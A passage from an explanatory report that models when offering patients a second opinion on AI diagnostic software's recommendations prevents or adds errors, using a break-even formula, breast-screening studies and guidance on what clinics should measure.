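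A second opinion is informative even when it agrees with the AI's recommendation. If the adviser has not seen the AI's answer, agreement lowers the chance that the recommendation is wrong from 5.6% to 1.9%. If the adviser has seen it, the chance falls only to 4.1%.

Suppose the software is much better, and only 10 of its 1,000 recommendations are wrong. 7 errors remain after the clinicians' review. The blinded adviser disputes roughly 5 of these, but also 79 of the 993 correct recommendations. The arbiter corrects about 4 errors and introduces about 12, so roughly 15 remain. The offer has roughly doubled the number of errors, although the adviser and the arbiter are as good as before.

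### The break-even point

The offer prevents errors only if the arbiter corrects more than it introduces. Let:

- *r* be the share of recommendations still wrong after the clinician's review
- *s* be the share of wrong recommendations that the adviser disputes
- *f* be the share of right recommendations that the adviser disputes
- *a* be the share of disputes that the arbiter settles correctly.

For each recommendation, the arbiter corrects an average of *r* × *s* × *a* errors and introduces (1 − *r*) × *f* × (1 − *a*). The two are equal when:

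*r* / (1 − *r*) = *f*(1 − *a*) / (*s* × *a*)

With the blinded adviser's numbers, the right-hand side is (0.08 × 0.15) / (0.70 × 0.85), or about 0.020, so *r* is about 2%. If clinicians correct 30% of the software's errors, a universal offer would help only if the software were wrong in more than about 28 cases per 1,000.

In this example, hiding the AI's answer from the adviser leaves fewer errors than showing it only if *r* is above about 2.2%. Below that, the harm from the blinded adviser disputing more correct recommendations outweighs the benefit of catching more errors.

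When software is accurate, these results favour choosing cases carefully over abandoning the offer. Suppose the service with 7 remaining errors could identify 100 doubtful cases that included 5 of those errors. In that group *r* is 5%, well above the break-even point. Giving only those 100 patients a blinded second opinion would leave about 5 errors among all 1,000, compared with 15 if everyone had one.

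### How good arbiters are

The break-even point depends heavily on the arbiter's accuracy. It is 2% when the arbiter is 85% accurate, 4.7% at 70%, and 0.6% at 95%.

Norwegian breast screening provides a rough check on the assumed 85%. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, discuss it if either is concerned, and consult a third radiologist if they cannot agree. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women. By their counts, the radiologists' first readings differed for 794 women who were diagnosed with cancer after recall or within two years. After discussion, 697 of these women (88%) were recalled. Of the women whose readings differed but who had no such diagnosis, about 77% were correctly not recalled.

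The formula can use separate accuracies for justified and unjustified disputes. At 88% for justified disputes and 77% for unjustified ones, the blinded adviser in the example would leave about 39 errors instead of 34, and the break-even point would be about 2.9%. The Norwegian figures are an imperfect guide, because the original radiologists took part in the discussions and recalling a healthy woman for tests is a milder mistake than operating on her. If cancers found at the next screening also count as missed, the 88% accuracy falls to 67%, but some of those cancers may not have been visible the first time.

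Arbiters may do worst on the errors that are hardest for humans to see. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second human reader with Google's software in past examinations of 45,602 women. Pairs of human readers then arbitrated under each screening centre's rules. Google employees were among the researchers.

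Arbitration removed many false alarms, raising the share of women without cancer who got the all-clear from 88.2% to 96.8%. But it also removed most of the software's early warnings. The first reader or the software had flagged 44 of the 136 cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, and 12 remained flagged after arbitration.

The arbiters had good reason to reject some of these warnings. Across all types, they overruled the software on 93 cancers it had flagged. Of the 84 with a known location, the software had marked the wrong place in 36, but in 24 it had marked the cancer and nothing else.

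If an arbiter upheld only 12 in 44 justified disputes but still settled 85% of the unjustified ones correctly, the break-even point in the invented example would be about 6%. That is above the example's 5.6%, so the offer would slightly increase the number of errors, because the arbiter would usually fail to recognise when the adviser had correctly noticed something others missed.

### What changes if the assumptions are wrong

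The example also assumes that every patient accepts the offer, that all errors are equally harmful and that delay does no harm. None of these assumptions will be exactly true in a clinic.

| If, instead | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Half the patients accept, chosen at random | The offer prevents 11 errors instead of 22, but the break-even point stays at 2% |
| Patients with doubtful recommendations accept more often | Each second opinion prevents more errors |
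| Mostly patients with simple cases accept | Each second opinion prevents fewer errors and may do harm |
| A new error is twice as costly as a corrected one | The break-even point rises to about 3.9% |
| A new error is half as costly as a corrected one | The break-even point falls to about 1% |
| Delay harms 1% of patients as much as an error would | About 10 of the 22 prevented errors are cancelled out |

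The harm from a wrong decision may differ between patients with the same diagnosis. If the knee patient's surgery is wrongly postponed, she will have more months of pain, but she can have the operation later. If the software had recommended waiting and an arbiter wrongly chose surgery, she could not undo the operation.

Clinicians might also check less carefully if they know that an adviser will look at the case. If they corrected only 10% of the software's errors instead of 30%, the blinded adviser would receive 72 cases with wrong recommendations and leave about 40 errors. That is still fewer than the 56 that would remain without an adviser, but 6 more than if the clinicians had kept checking as carefully as before.

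### What to measure

A service cannot tell just from how often advisers disagree whether it is in the situation with 80 wrong recommendations or the one with 10. In the example, the blinded adviser disputes 115 cases per 1,000 in the first situation and 84 in the second. These rates are fairly close, but the offer helps in one situation and harms in the other.

To estimate *r*, experts who have seen none of the earlier opinions should judge a random sample of cases, including those in which everyone agreed. Without the agreed cases, nobody would find the errors that the adviser missed. If 5.6% of recommendations were wrong, checking 500 cases would usually estimate that rate to within 2 percentage points. But only about 28 of the 500 would be errors, so the estimate of the share the adviser caught could easily be off by 17 percentage points. Small clinics would need to pool their results.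 Patient follow-up should supplement the experts' judgement, since the experts can be wrong too.

The service should also check whether advisers followed the planned procedure. Time stamps can show whether they recorded their judgement before opening the AI's answer. Waiting times and costs show how much time and money second opinions divert from other patients' care.

*Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* suggests a short comprehension test with a target of at least 80%, a median rating for trust and clarity of at least 4 out of 5, and counts of how many patients opt out or ask for a human-only review. An average of 80% could hide very poor understanding among people who struggle to read the clinic's language, so the service should break down the results by language, education and income. It should also break down the numbers of patients who receive the offer, accept it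 and change their treatment in this way. NHS England's monthly figures on who makes Martha's Rule calls and what follows are a good model, but they do not link patients' backgrounds to the outcomes of their calls.

Even complete records would not show whether the offer made patients better off. A service that plans to introduce it gradually could choose at random which clinics start first, then compare unnecessary operations, missed diagnoses, pain and regret a year later between patients at those clinics and patients at clinics that had not yet started.
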